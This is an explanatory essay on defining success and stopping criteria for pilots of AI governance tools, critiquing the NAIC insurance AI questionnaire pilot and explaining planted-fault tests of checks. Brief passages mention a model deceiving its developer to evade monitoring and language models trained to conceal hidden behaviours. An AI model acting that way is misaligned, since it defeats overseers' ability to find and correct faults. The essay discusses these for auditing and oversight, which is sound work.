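# Setting success and stopping criteria in advance for pilots of AI governance mechanisms

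## What is being piloted, and what does it mean to define success in advance?

An AI governance mechanism is a procedure meant to make the developers or users of artificial intelligence safer or more accountable, such as an audit, a registry of accidents or a duty to report to a ministry. Governments, regulators and AI companies sometimes pilot one, which means trying it on a limited group for a limited time before deciding whether to adopt it more widely. *Evaluating Policy in Government*, the British government's guidance for civil servants, includes the questions of what success or failure would look like and how the results will affect whether to continue, change or stop the scheme. Defining success in advance means answering both questions in writing before any results come in.

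### What the mechanisms are for

Audits and assessments check a system or a company against some standard. In an impact assessment, the organisation that wants to use an AI system usually works through a set of questions about likely harms before it starts. In an audit, an outsider does the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of the most capable models as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on access to non-public information. These audits are meant to let users, insurers and governments find out whether promised safeguards exist without taking the company's word for it. The paper proposes four levels of audit, graded by how much confidence they give. The lowest matches the best of current practice. Nobody can yet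 carry out audits at the top two levels, which is one reason the paper calls for pilots.

An incident registry collects reports of harm, or near harm, from AI systems already in use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests before release cover only the failures somebody thought of, so the rest must be found afterwards. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), reporting should support continuous learning, narrow the information gap between government and industry, and help coordinate repairs. Definitions of an incident vary a good deal. The EU's AI Act requires actual harm for a "serious incident", while California's law SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody has yet been harmed. Two registries can therefore count different events as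 incidents, which matters for any pilot that relies on those counts. There is still plenty of room for pilots, since fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Compute reporting means telling an authority how much computing power went into training a model. The amount is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetical operations, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the total as a proxy for what a model may be able to do. Reporting is meant to give governments early warning. Until recently, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), they learned of a new leading model only when its maker announced it or chose to tell them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model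 trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk and attaches extra duties to it. An American executive order, which *Beyond Training* (2026) lists as revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no regime has an independent technical means of checking the figures that companies report.

### An invented pilot

Each of these purposes has to be turned into something countable before a pilot can show that a mechanism has failed to achieve it. Suppose that a national procurement office handles 200 purchases of AI software in six months and wants to know whether to require an impact-assessment form before each one. It randomly selects 100 purchases for which officials fill in the form, and they make the other 100 as they always have. The second group is the comparison, the evidence of what would have happened without the form.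 Afterwards, a panel that does not know which purchases had a form reads every contract and counts those with a serious problem that the officials overlooked, such as a clause that lets the vendor reuse citizens' data. That count is the indicator, the quantity by which the office judges the form.

Before the first purchase the office publishes this:

| Purchases with an overlooked problem, compared with the group without the form | Name of the result | What happens next |
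|---|---|---|
| At least 20 fewer | Success criterion met | The head of procurement makes the form compulsory within 60 days |
| 5 to 19 fewer | Amber zone | The team revises the form once and repeats the pilot on new purchases; a second result short of 20 ends the scheme |
| At most 4 fewer, or no fewer at all | Kill criterion met | The head of procurement withdraws the form within 30 days and publishes the result |

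The right-hand column is the decision rule: who does what, and by when, for each possible result. Now say the panel finds 30 overlooked problems without the form and 12 with it. The difference is 18. An official who likes the form would be tempted to call that a success, near enough, and one who hates paperwork would call it a miss. Under the rule the answer is already there, and it is to revise the form and try again. (The thresholds of 20 and 5 are chosen for easy arithmetic. Real ones need a calculation of what the form costs and how far such counts drift by chance.)

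A difference of 3 would contradict the prediction "Officials with the form will overlook a serious problem in at least 20 fewer purchases per hundred," because the office has fixed the number, the comparison, the judges and the date. A more familiar sort of objective is "The pilot will determine whether the form helps officials buy AI responsibly." A difference of 18 fits that objective, and so does a difference of zero if officials say in a survey that the form made them think. If they ignored the form altogether, the office can still report useful lessons about uptake. The office meets this objective by holding the pilot, whatever the result.

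The kill criterion specifies when to stop, which the success criterion does not. Without it, a form that scores 3 has missed its target, but the office may keep revising and extending it for years. Meeting the kill criterion doesn't mean that the pilot went badly. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review of piloting for the British Cabinet Office, recommended that departments treat a pilot that exposes a flawed policy as a success, since it may have spared them a larger embarrassment.

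### Exploring and testing

The invented pilot tests a finished form to settle whether to adopt it. The office could have run an earlier pilot to work out how to build the form, by finding out which questions officials skip, where they misread it and how long it takes. Jowell separated process pilots, which explore how best to deliver a policy, from impact pilots, which measure its effects against a comparison. He wanted departments to state a pilot's purpose beforehand, because the methods and timetable depend on it. He also thought a pilot should not go ahead where the policy is already fixed, because it would be redundant.

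An exploratory pilot is not meant to prove an effect, but it can still have a stopping point, such as a date by which some version must be usable. The pilots that Brundage and colleagues want for their two highest audit levels are exploratory, because the methods for those audits still have to be invented.

The same data cannot be used both to revise the form and to give it a fair test. Suppose the office rewrites the form five times during its 100 purchases, each time after seeing what officials had overlooked. By the end, the form covers exactly the problems that those purchases happened to contain, so its score on them will overstate how well it would work on new purchases. The pooled count also mixes results from several versions of the form, when only the last is being considered for adoption.

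The choice of indicator can mislead in a similar way. A team that is exploring should look at many quantities, but some may appear to improve by luck. If it follows 20 unrelated indicators, each with a one-in-twenty chance of showing an improvement by luck alone, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the team then chooses that indicator as its success criterion, the existing data will already meet it. The team can avoid this by freezing the form, writing the criteria and then collecting data on new purchases.

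Jowell conceded that many pilots pursue both aims. A pilot can do so as long as it doesn't evaluate the tool on the same cases used to develop it. One of his case studies was a British scheme to keep low-paid workers in their jobs. A team first designed the policy and its evaluation. The plan for the second phase combined random assignment with a study of how delivery went at six sites. Studying delivery doesn't compromise a test if any resulting changes are saved for the next version.

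### Success of what, and for whom?

Even if the form fails its test, the minister who announced it may have gained from announcing it. Marsh and McConnell (2010), in *Towards a framework for establishing policy success*, distinguished between process, programme and political success. McConnell defines these terms in *Policy Success, Policy Failure and Grey Areas In-Between*. A process succeeds when a government gets its policy through with its aims intact, by means that people accept as legitimate and with a lasting coalition behind it. A programme succeeds when it produces the results the government wanted. Political success means a better reputation, better electoral prospects or firmer control of the agenda. His example of political success with a poor programme is Concorde, which helped Anglo-French relations but failed commercially. Between success and failure he places three grades,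 "resilient", "conflicted" and "precarious". These resemble an amber zone, but an analyst assigns them by judgement, without numerical thresholds.

Mark Bovens objected that process does not belong on the same list as programme and political success, because both the making of a policy and its outcomes can succeed or fail in either sense. Marsh and McConnell welcomed the refinement in a published reply. *“Success” in policy piloting* (Checkland, Hammond and colleagues, 2023) then adapted Bovens's version to pilots. It added a third stage after process and outcomes, the pilot's longer-term effects, because a pilot is supposed to lead to something after it ends.

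They applied the scheme to the Vanguard programme of the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which ran from 2015 to 2018 at 50 sites and tried out ways of joining up hospital, community and social care. *What remains after the money ends?* (Wattal, Checkland and colleagues, 2024) puts the programme's cost at about £389 million and the population covered at around 5 million. The verdicts below are from the standpoint of the sponsor, NHS England. "Political" refers more to gains in money and influence within the state than to party advantage.

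| Stage | As a programme | As politics |
|---|---|---|
| Process | All 50 sites were running within six months of the launch | NHS England used the quick start to argue for more funding |
| Outcomes | Emergency admissions fell slightly, late and mainly at the care-home sites; length of hospital stay did not change | NHS England cited the better admissions figures in its 2019 plan as evidence of success |
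| Longer-term effects | Only the care-home model spread widely; NHS England published no overall evaluation report | NHS England presented later reforms as building on what the Vanguards had taught |

So a pilot can run smoothly, achieve nothing and still help its sponsor. The Vanguards nearly fit this pattern, though admissions did fall a little. The evidence for the political column is also weaker. Checkland and colleagues show that NHS England used the Vanguards to argue for money and that a five-year funding deal followed in 2018, but the money might have come anyway. They plausibly suggest that officially declaring success early made it harder to study candidly what had gone wrong.

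The Vanguards also mixed exploring with testing. NHS England at first let the sites design their own services and set their own objectives, an approach that Checkland and colleagues class as "generative" experimentation, in which people refine an idea through constant feedback. Halfway through, NHS England made the final year's funding depend on two measures, emergency admissions and length of stay. *A protocol for a multi-site cohort study*, written for a different NHS reform, reports that problems of design and data collection made it almost impossible to establish which parts of the Vanguard programme had led to improvement.

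Timing made the Vanguard programme even harder to judge. Wattal and colleagues compared 29 Vanguard sites with 175 areas outside the programme, and followed them for 22 months after it ended. At the care-home sites, admissions fell relative to the comparison areas from the first year, but the benefit faded once the support stopped. At the sites that served whole local populations, a benefit appeared only in the third year and then lasted through most of the follow-up. A stopping criterion applied after two years would have closed the whole-population sites just before they showed a benefit, while a success criterion applied at the end of the third year would have passed the care-home sites just before their benefit shrank. A criterion therefore needs to specify when it will be applied, and someone has to justify that date.

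Those who authorise a pilot and those who design it give different weight to the criteria for success. Andrews (2026), in *Whose Success Counts?*, asked 121 practitioners how often they consider each of 30 criteria, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). For whether a policy enhances its patrons' reputation, politicians in executive posts averaged 4.25 and policy designers 3.30. For electoral effects, the averages were 4.10 and 3.30. Politicians also often considered whether a programme achieved its goals (4.15), but designers did so more often (4.63). The sample is small, with only 26 politicians, all of them former students on executive courses, and people may well understate how often they think about elections. The pattern agrees with Ettelt's (2014) research on policy pilots, reported in *Let's be honest that pilots are not just about testing*, which found that policy-makers want defensible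 proof of success and are uneasy about the damaging findings that a rigorous evaluation can also produce.

A policy can also succeed as a programme but fail politically. Andrews gives the example of Australia's 2011 carbon price, under which emissions from electricity fell by 7 to 11 per cent while household power bills rose. The government that introduced it lost the 2013 election, and the scheme was repealed in 2014. Evaluators who had set criteria only for the programme would still have judged it a success.

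## Do AI governance pilots say in advance what would count as success or failure?

In 2026, insurance regulators in 12 American states piloted a set of questions about insurers' use of AI without saying in advance what result would count as success or end the scheme. They did publish a list of objectives and the month of the adoption vote beforehand. One case can't represent the whole field, but this one is easy to check because the regulators put their plan, drafts and minutes online.

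### The tool

American states regulate insurance separately, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023, NAIC adopted a bulletin to guide insurers in using AI consistently with existing law. In summer 2025, one of its working groups proposed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a questionnaire that state examiners can send to insurers. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reports that examiners do not have to use it.

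The questionnaire has four parts. In Exhibit A, an insurer counts its AI systems and models in each area of its business, such as marketing, underwriting and claims. In Exhibit B, it describes how it governs them. Exhibit C covers the models that the insurer itself rates as high-risk, and Exhibit D covers the data that go into its models. An examiner who learns from Exhibit A that a company barely uses AI can skip the other three.

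The working group later renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that it is a common way to gather evidence, not a certificate, a rating or a new law.

### Five objectives and no threshold

The states listed five objectives in NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), a draft plan from February. Two were to "determine whether the Tool helps" insurers explain clearly how they govern AI, and whether it helps regulators better understand how companies use AI and apply standard governance practices. The other three were to support improvements to the tool, help create long-term recommendations for examinations, and identify what further training regulators need.

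Almost any pilot will produce suggestions for improving a questionnaire and ideas for training. But this pilot could fail to meet its objectives about explaining and understanding, because the tool might confuse insurers or give examiners no new information. The states did not define how much help would be enough or who would judge it, so the plan could not settle a dispute about whether those objectives had been met. If 60 per cent of the insurers reported that the tool had helped them explain themselves, a regulator could cite that majority as evidence of success, while a trade association could cite the other 40 per cent as evidence of failure.

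The table scores the pilot on eight items, based on the February plan and on minutes from February, June and August 2026. The invented procurement pilot would pass all eight.

| Item | NAIC pilot | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Testable claim | The tool "helps" insurers explain and regulators understand, by an unstated amount | Partly |
| Indicator | None named; regulators collected comments and survey answers | No |
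| Threshold for success | None | No |
| Comparison | None | No |
| Decision rule | The body that votes and the month of the vote, but no link between results and votes | Partly |
| Kill criterion | None | No |
| Independent evaluator | None; the pilot states and NAIC staff reviewed their own tool | No |
| Adoption date set before the results | A vote in November 2026 | Yes |

A "yes" in the last row is a warning sign. The score for the decision rule is generous, because the plan specifies who decides and when but includes nothing to constrain their decision.

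The states wanted to learn whether regulators would "better understand" insurers' AI, but even with a threshold they would have had trouble telling, because the plan included no comparison. It doesn't call for other examiners to review similar companies without the tool, or for a record of what examiners knew at the start. The regulators in the pilot also received several training sessions on data science, compliance and governance, and held calls with one another nearly every week. If they understood insurers' AI better by September, the reason might be the training, the calls, or six months of paying attention to the subject.

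The participating states had volunteered, Miguel Romero of NAIC's staff told a meeting recorded by NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Regulators who volunteer to test an AI questionnaire are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't, so the tool may be less useful in other states. Hilton reported in December 2025 that ten companies would take part, but the February plan names ten states and gives no number of insurers.

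### Compulsory for insurers

The pilot was voluntary for states but compulsory for insurers. Trade groups from across the industry objected to this in a joint letter of 5 December 2025, which Hilton quotes. They also complained of a "lack of detail and guidance around the proposed pilot", and objected that it had no defined duration and that regulators could apparently penalise companies for what it uncovered. They asked for participation to be voluntary for companies, and for regulators to use the answers only to develop the tool.

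The February plan gave dates for the pilot, which addressed the complaint about duration. It did not remove the risk of penalties, and the states expressly kept their freedom to take other regulatory action on AI during the pilot. Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chaired the working group, told the life insurers' association in February that he believed selected companies would have to take part.

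The regulators' compulsory pilot was a better test of the tool than the voluntary pilot with immunity that the industry wanted. Insurers that volunteer are likely to have their AI governance in good order, and those promised immunity have less reason to hide problems. Results from such companies would be weak evidence of how the tool performs in a real examination, where a company may have poor governance and be reluctant to disclose it. Compulsion does burden companies that did not volunteer, which is a reason to define beforehand what the pilot is meant to find out.

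NAIC's minutes of 17 February record two requests from trade groups about feedback on the pilot. Miranda Motter of AHIP, the health insurers' association, wanted the background document to provide for formal, structured input that regulators could report as part of the pilot. Lindsey Stephani of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies asked for regular public reporting of the feedback. The states later developed a survey of the participating companies, but as of June, three months into the pilot, they had not sent it out.

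### What the regulators called effective

The pilot began in March 2026 and grew to 12 states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania. Each state could adapt the questions to its needs. Some sent the tool as part of an examination they had already planned, either of an insurer's finances or of how it treats its customers (a market conduct examination). Others used it as a stand-alone questionnaire.

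This freedom is practical, because state laws differ and an examiner should not have to ask a life insurer about car claims. It also makes the results hard to combine. One insurer might answer only Exhibit A during a scheduled examination, and another might answer all four exhibits in a separate exercise. If the first found the tool easy and the second found it burdensome, regulators could not tell whether the difference came from the questions, the setting or the companies. A short set of questions that every state had to ask unchanged would have given regulators some results they could pool.

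According to NAIC's (2026) minutes of 1 June, Coral Manning of Wisconsin's insurance department reported that the participating states were moving at different speeds. Some had sent Exhibits A or B and were reading the replies, at least one had reached Exhibit C, and others had not yet sent any inquiries. Manning also described the tool as effective in letting states tailor their use of it to individual companies. But the states had already given themselves permission to do this in the plan. It is useful to know that they could do it in practice, but this doesn't show whether insurers explained themselves more clearly or examiners understood more.

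Nicole Crockett of Florida gave a second verdict at the working group's meeting on 13 August. According to NAIC's minutes, she commented that the pilot process had been effective because of the states' continued engagement and strong collaboration. This is a claim about process, in McConnell's sense, and it may well be true, since regulators from 12 states met almost weekly for five months. But they could have collaborated well even if the tool gave them no useful information about insurers.

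Neither remark was a formal finding, and both may have been meant only as encouragement. Still, the word "effective" was recorded twice before the pilot ended, both times about something other than the stated objectives. Because no indicator had been fixed in advance, people could treat any favourable observation as evidence that the pilot was working.

At the same August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators that insurers should decide in advance which changes to a model or its data should lead to another review. He said that monitoring should lead to action, and that a dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to any change. Mary Block of Vermont welcomed the idea of planning how to shut down a system that fails. The tool includes a question about how the insurer assesses whether its AI governance is effective and how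 it modifies that governance, but the regulators had no comparable plan for the tool itself.

### Decisions the regulators left to the pilot

The regulators never specified what would end the whole scheme, but they put off several narrower decisions until they had evidence from the pilot.

The most contested issue concerned generalised linear models (GLMs), a standard statistical technique for estimating, for example, how a driver's age relates to the chance of an accident. Stephani argued in February that the definition of an AI system should exclude them, along with other predictive models. Another trade association wanted the tool to focus more on new systems and less on models that states have long regulated. Block preferred to keep GLMs in for now and use the pilot to help decide whether to exclude them.

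That is a good use of a pilot. The states could have agreed to drop GLMs if examiners learned something new from the GLM answers of fewer than, say, one insurer in ten, but they set no such rule. In June, Stephani asked again whether predictive models were in scope, and Manning replied that the group was still collecting comments from individual states. In July the working group heard a panel of actuarial organisations on the subject.

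Version 5.0, which the group introduced at the end of August, kept GLMs. It describes them as one machine-learning technique among others and gives them their own columns in Exhibit A, separate from generative AI and other models, so an examiner can see when a company uses only GLMs and decide to ask nothing more. This compromise is sensible and may reflect what the states learned. But in the summary of changes to NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, staff credit several edits to pilot feedback without giving any counts or findings. They cite no pilot evidence for the treatment of GLMs, so an outsider cannot tell whether the pilot changed anyone's mind about it.

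Version 5.0 made the pilot's existing scope explicit and gave examiners an easier way to narrow an individual inquiry. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*, published on 17 September 2026, reported that NAIC was broadening the pilot's scope, but the drafts suggest a more modest change. The February version already treated AI and machine learning together in its opening paragraph, and the February minutes show that GLMs were in scope before the pilot began.

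The general narrowing that Houdek had suggested was likely did not happen. He told the trade groups on 17 February that the regulators would keep the scope broad to collect as much information as possible, and that feedback from the pilot states would help to refine and narrow it. One request was to delete the word "augment" from Exhibit A. Under the existing wording, any model that augments decisions about consumers counts as having a direct impact on them, and the life insurers feared that this could cover almost anything. Houdek kept the word for the pilot but said it might be narrowed later. Version 5.0 still includes it, but narrows the tool in another way by letting a regulator set a materiality threshold, so that companies can leave out what falls below it.

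Exhibits C and D followed a similar course. Some in the industry wanted to remove them, and Romero replied in February that regulators were not ready to consider this before testing them. Version 5.0 kept both exhibits, with edits. The working group never specified what test results would count as failure for Exhibit C, so it is hard to see how the exhibit could have failed.

Another question was whether market conduct examiners and financial examiners should share one tool. The December 2025 minutes in NAIC (2026) record that the drafting group chose a single tool because regulators were short of resources, and left any split for other committees to consider later. In June, a lawyer on one of the working group's panels reported that companies found some of the questions for financial examinations better suited to consumer protection. The regulators had at least openly given a reason for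 their choice that did not depend on the pilot.

### Improving the tool or testing it

Much of this would be fine in an exploratory pilot. In February, Houdek described the exercise as a chance to learn what works, what doesn't and what needs refining. That matches Jowell's process pilot. For that purpose, it makes sense to let 12 states adapt the questions, and a pass mark would be premature. In November 2025, Ommen similarly cautioned against being too rigid about how states used the tool. But he also described the pilot as a way to gauge the tool's effectiveness, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025). The February objectives combine the same two aims.

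The stakes were also modest, because states would use the finished tool voluntarily from 2027 and could drop it if they found it useless. The regulators could reasonably have settled for a low threshold, such as most examiners reporting that the answers had changed how they planned an examination. Setting that threshold in advance would have taken only a sentence in the plan and a question in a survey.

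They could also have done the two jobs in turn, because the states moved at such different speeds that some had not contacted any insurer by June. The early states could have used the spring to find out which questions were confusing. The working group could then have frozen a revised version and had the late states try it on companies that had never seen the earlier one. This would have taken more time than the timetable allowed.

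### A November vote

Before the pilot began, the working group had scheduled the vote for NAIC's fall meeting in November. The February plan gives the pilot's start as January 2026 in one place and March in another, and its end as September. The states started in March, which made the pilot seven months long instead of nine, but the date of the vote didn't change.

Setting a decision date is good practice, but it becomes a problem when the people in charge have prepared for only one decision. In February the plan was still to "consider" the tool for adoption, and Houdek talked of possibly adopting it, though the minutes of the same meeting also give formal adoption as the objective. By 13 August Houdek described the goal as finalising the supplement and adopting it at the fall meeting. The minutes of NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026) show that Block repeated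 the goal of adoption to the parent committee the next day. Members could still vote no or postpone, but the published timetable has no entry for a second trial, a delay or a withdrawal.

The group also planned to draft new versions while the pilot was still gathering evidence. It would write version 5.0 from feedback received by 1 August, two months before the pilot ended, and take public comments on it throughout September. The company survey stayed open until 30 September, and the answers would feed into version 6.0 in October. The public would have 14 days to read version 6.0, and version 7.0 would go to the vote. NAIC warned in its slides that some states might not finish by the end of September. Anything those states learned after the vote could influence only later editions.

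Members would therefore be voting on a text that no state had been scheduled to try out. This matters more because the text had changed a fair amount. The main table in Exhibit A had six columns in the February draft and has ten in version 5.0. Regulators now explicitly request an inventory of the company's models, with up to seven pieces of information on each, which the earlier version only implied. New definitions cover agentic AI, direct consumer impact and material financial impact. Many of these changes are probably improvements, and several respond to complaints that the definitions were unclear. However, the workload that insurers reported in the survey was for an earlier version of the questionnaire.

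The agenda for NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026) scheduled the meeting for mid-November in Dallas. The vote to adopt or postpone the tool would show whether any members were dissatisfied, but it could not show whether the tool had met its criteria, because the tool had none.

Britain's medicines regulator also began the second phase of a scheme before publishing the findings of its pilot. In the scheme, called AI Airlock, the regulator works with makers of AI medical devices to find out where existing rules fit the devices badly. The pilot covered four products. The second phase started in April 2025, and the pilot report appeared in October. Officials may already have known the main findings in April, but outsiders could not check the expansion against the report for another six months.

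## How is a hoped-for effect turned into a test that can fail?

To test whether an oversight tool will make AI safer, the organisers of a pilot have to say which decision the pilot will inform and how the tool is supposed to prevent harm. They then pick a part of that process to measure, find something to compare it with, set thresholds, and commit someone to an action for each result. At every step, they could choose an easier, vaguer option that would leave the pilot unable to fail.

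Imagine a welfare ministry whose agencies use AI systems to help decide benefit claims. A few of the systems have serious faults, such as wrongly refusing people who have recently moved house. The ministry is considering requiring an outside team to check each new system before an agency uses it, at $200,000 per check.

### The decision and the causal chain

The ministry could write that on 1 March its top official will use the pilot's results to decide whether agencies must have every new system checked, so that somebody has to act differently if the results are bad. This is stronger than writing that the pilot "will inform our approach to AI assurance", which would be true whatever the results.

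Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose taking action D only if Conf(D | E), the confidence that the evidence E gives in that decision, is greater than a threshold τ(D). They want organisations to set the threshold in advance, and to set it higher where human safety is at stake. They don't specify how to calculate the confidence, so a ministry that adopted the rule would still have to work out its own values. More usefully, they separate whether an AI system may operate from whether it deserves more funding. The same distinction applies to oversight tools, because a sound check can still cost more than it saves.

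*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading American law firm that piloted an AI assistant for more than a year, reportedly without rigorous metrics connecting it to productivity or profit. Pilots of AI governance mechanisms face the same difficulty.

Once the decision is clear, the ministry needs to spell out why the check should work. "Checks make AI safer" skips most of the story. *Evaluating Policy in Government* recommends drawing a theory of change, a map of how a policy should lead to its aims. For the ministry it would run like this:

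1. Agencies submit their systems.
2. The checkers get the access and documents they need.
3. They find the serious faults.
4. The agencies repair those faults.
5. Fewer people lose benefits to which they are entitled.

Any step in the chain can fail. If each of the five steps works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, each would look successful in a progress report, but only about 33 per cent (0.8⁵) of serious faults would end in harm avoided.

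A count of participating agencies shows only whether agencies submit their systems. A satisfaction survey also shows whether they found the process bearable, and perhaps whether the checkers got their documents. Neither shows whether the checkers find the faults, because agencies cannot report faults that nobody noticed. A team that missed every fault might still get excellent ratings for being quick and polite. The insurance regulators' pilot had this weakness because it relied on comments and a survey.

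Participation counts can justify ending a scheme, even though they can't justify adopting it. If hardly any agency submits a system, the later steps can't happen. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016), a reporting guideline for pilot trials in medicine, gives the example of a workshop programme for family doctors. Its researchers wanted at least half of the medical groups they contacted to take part, 70 per cent of the recruited doctors to attend all three workshops, and average satisfaction of at least 65 per cent. Only 24 per cent of the groups joined, which was useful to know before anyone paid for a larger trial. But even if the programme had met all these targets, the researchers would not have known whether it improved anybody's treatment.

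### Which link to observe

The ministry cares most about people losing benefits, but a small pilot often cannot measure that. If a proportion p of systems have a serious fault, the chance that a pilot of n systems includes no faulty ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 per cent and 20 systems, there is a 36 per cent chance that the pilot would contain no serious fault for the checkers to find.

The ministry would have to check 59 systems to raise the chance of including at least one real fault to 95 per cent, and a single fault would be very little evidence of how often the checkers succeed. To expect 20 real faults, it would have to check 400 systems at a total cost of $80 million. Even then, it would not know how many faults the checkers had missed.

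The ministry can plant faults and see whether the checkers find them, which is a far cheaper test. It then has to admit it is assuming that agencies will repair the faults the checkers find and that the repairs will protect claimants. Records of how agencies handled earlier warnings would give some support for the first assumption.

The organisers also need permission to test. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed an AI platform contract prohibiting any "test or review" of the platform. The clause was removed in last-minute negotiations. A ministry that discovers such a clause after the pilot has begun may have only the participation count to report.

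### Planted faults

The number of issues that the checkers raise would be a weak indicator for the check, because they could increase it by listing trivial ones. A stronger indicator is the share of planted serious faults that they identify in their written reports within the normal time.

In a planted-fault test, one team puts a known fault in each of a set of systems and doesn't tell the checkers what the faults are. The checkers examine the systems as they would any others. The organisers then compare the checkers' reports with the list of faults, using rules written beforehand for what counts as finding one. For example, if a planted fault affects people who have moved house, reporting that "the system may be unfair to some groups" should not count as finding it.

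*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal asked 607 of its reviewers to assess reports of medical trials, each with nine major errors that the researchers had added. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers read each of the three papers, and the average number of major errors they found ranged from 2.58 to 3.0, or about 30 per cent. Counting completed reviews would not have shown how many errors the reviewers missed.

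The result depends on which faults the organisers plant. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automated investigator could uncover hidden behaviours in 56 language models. The behaviours were of 14 kinds, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and the models were trained not to reveal them when asked. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were much easier to find than those learned from demonstrations. A ministry that plants only easy faults could therefore detect, say, 80 per cent of them in the pilot but far fewer faults in practice. It would do better to model the planted faults on past failures and let someone with no stake in the check choose them.

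The test also needs some systems without planted faults. Otherwise a team that declares every system faulty and lists every fault it can think of will get a perfect score.

### Compared with what?

Suppose that the outside team finds 14 of 20 planted faults, and the agencies' own testers find 8 of those 14 when they try the same systems. The outside check has then added 6 faults, or 30 per cent of those planted. One way to build this comparison into the test is to plant only faults that the agencies' testers have already missed, so that every discovery is a gain.

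Srivastava and Sah give the example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and both report 94 per cent accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, recorded when doctors overrode it and kept an audit trail. The other let doctors use it as they pleased. Only the first can compare the system with the earlier standard of care and defend its decision to keep it.

To measure the check's effect on benefit claims, a pilot would need to compare agencies. *Evaluating Policy in Government* suggests several ways to do this without permanently denying anyone the policy. The ministry could introduce the check in stages, in random order, and use the agencies still waiting as the comparison. If it had good historical data, it could test whether wrongful refusals fell faster in agencies with the check than in others that had previously followed the same trend. The guidance also says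 that a trial of several versions of a policy need not include a group without it. Such a trial would be enough if the ministry only wanted to find the best version, but it couldn't show that any version is better than no check.

### A kill criterion from costs

"The check should find most serious faults" is a weak threshold, and "at least 70 per cent" is not much better if someone picked 70 because it sounded reasonable. Costs can justify the choice of number.

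Let C be the cost of checking one system, q the probability that it has a serious fault which the agency's own tests have missed, and L the loss that the ministry avoids by catching that fault. If the check detects a fraction d of such faults, it saves d × q × L per system on average. It pays for itself when that is more than C, so the break-even detection rate is:

d = C / (qL)

If C is $200,000, q is 5 per cent and L is $8 million, then qL is $400,000 and the break-even detection rate, C/qL, is 50 per cent. A check that finds fewer than half of the serious faults loses money, so 50 per cent is a defensible threshold for the kill criterion.

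The result depends on the estimate of q, the share of systems with serious faults. If q were 10 per cent, the check would break even at a detection rate of 25 per cent. If it were 2.5 per cent, even a perfect check would only just break even, and below that no check could. A planted-fault test cannot measure q, because the organisers decide how many faults to plant. The ministry would have to estimate it separately, for instance by examining a random sample of systems already in use. The American patent and trademark office did something similar with its register. The Regulatory Review's *How Federal Agencies Have Used Rigorous Policy Pilots to Learn* reports that a pilot of randomised audits helped to document inaccuracies in the register.

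L is even harder to set because it includes harm to claimants, and people will disagree about how to value that harm in dollars. They can at least argue about it before they know from the results which value would let the scheme continue.

The formula also assumes that agencies repair every fault the checkers find. If they repair only 80 per cent, the break-even rate rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. False alarms also raise it. If the checkers wrongly flag a fraction f of sound systems, and each false alarm costs F, the condition becomes d > (C + (1 − q)fF) / (qL). With false alarms on 10 per cent of sound systems at $500,000 each, the check has to find 62 per cent of serious faults. These are good reasons to set the success criterion well above 50 per cent, say at 80 per cent.

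### Red, amber and green in clinical trials

Medical researchers have plenty of experience with thresholds like these. Before or during a large trial, they often run a pilot to see whether enough patients will join, follow the treatment and return to have their results measured. The thresholds that determine whether the trial goes ahead are called progression criteria. In *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials*, Avery, Williamson and colleagues (2017) recommended a traffic-light system for these criteria: green to continue, amber to amend the trial and red to stop because its problems can't be fixed.

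The traffic-light format spread quickly. Herbert, Julious and Goodacre (2019), in *Progression criteria in trials with an internal pilot*, looked at British publicly funded trials whose first phase served as a pilot. Two of the 17 trials with funding approved in 2015 used traffic lights, compared with 16 of the 26 approved a year later.

One of their model examples is the EASI-SWITCH trial, which expected each site to recruit 1.7 patients a month. At 75 per cent of that rate or more (green), the trial would continue after the team had dealt with any obstacles. Between 50 and 75 per cent (amber), it would add sites, which suits a problem of slow recruitment. Below 50 per cent (red), the steering committee and the funder would review whether the trial was viable. Herbert and colleagues still pointed out that a trial recruiting at 75 per cent of its target could stay green and end up with too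 few patients to answer its question.

Other advice from Avery and colleagues also applies to governance pilots. They prefer a recruitment rate per centre per month to a total by a fixed date, because centres often open late, and a low total could then mean either slow recruitment or a late start. They also warn against piloting only at enthusiastic centres. The insurance regulators ran this risk by relying on volunteer states.

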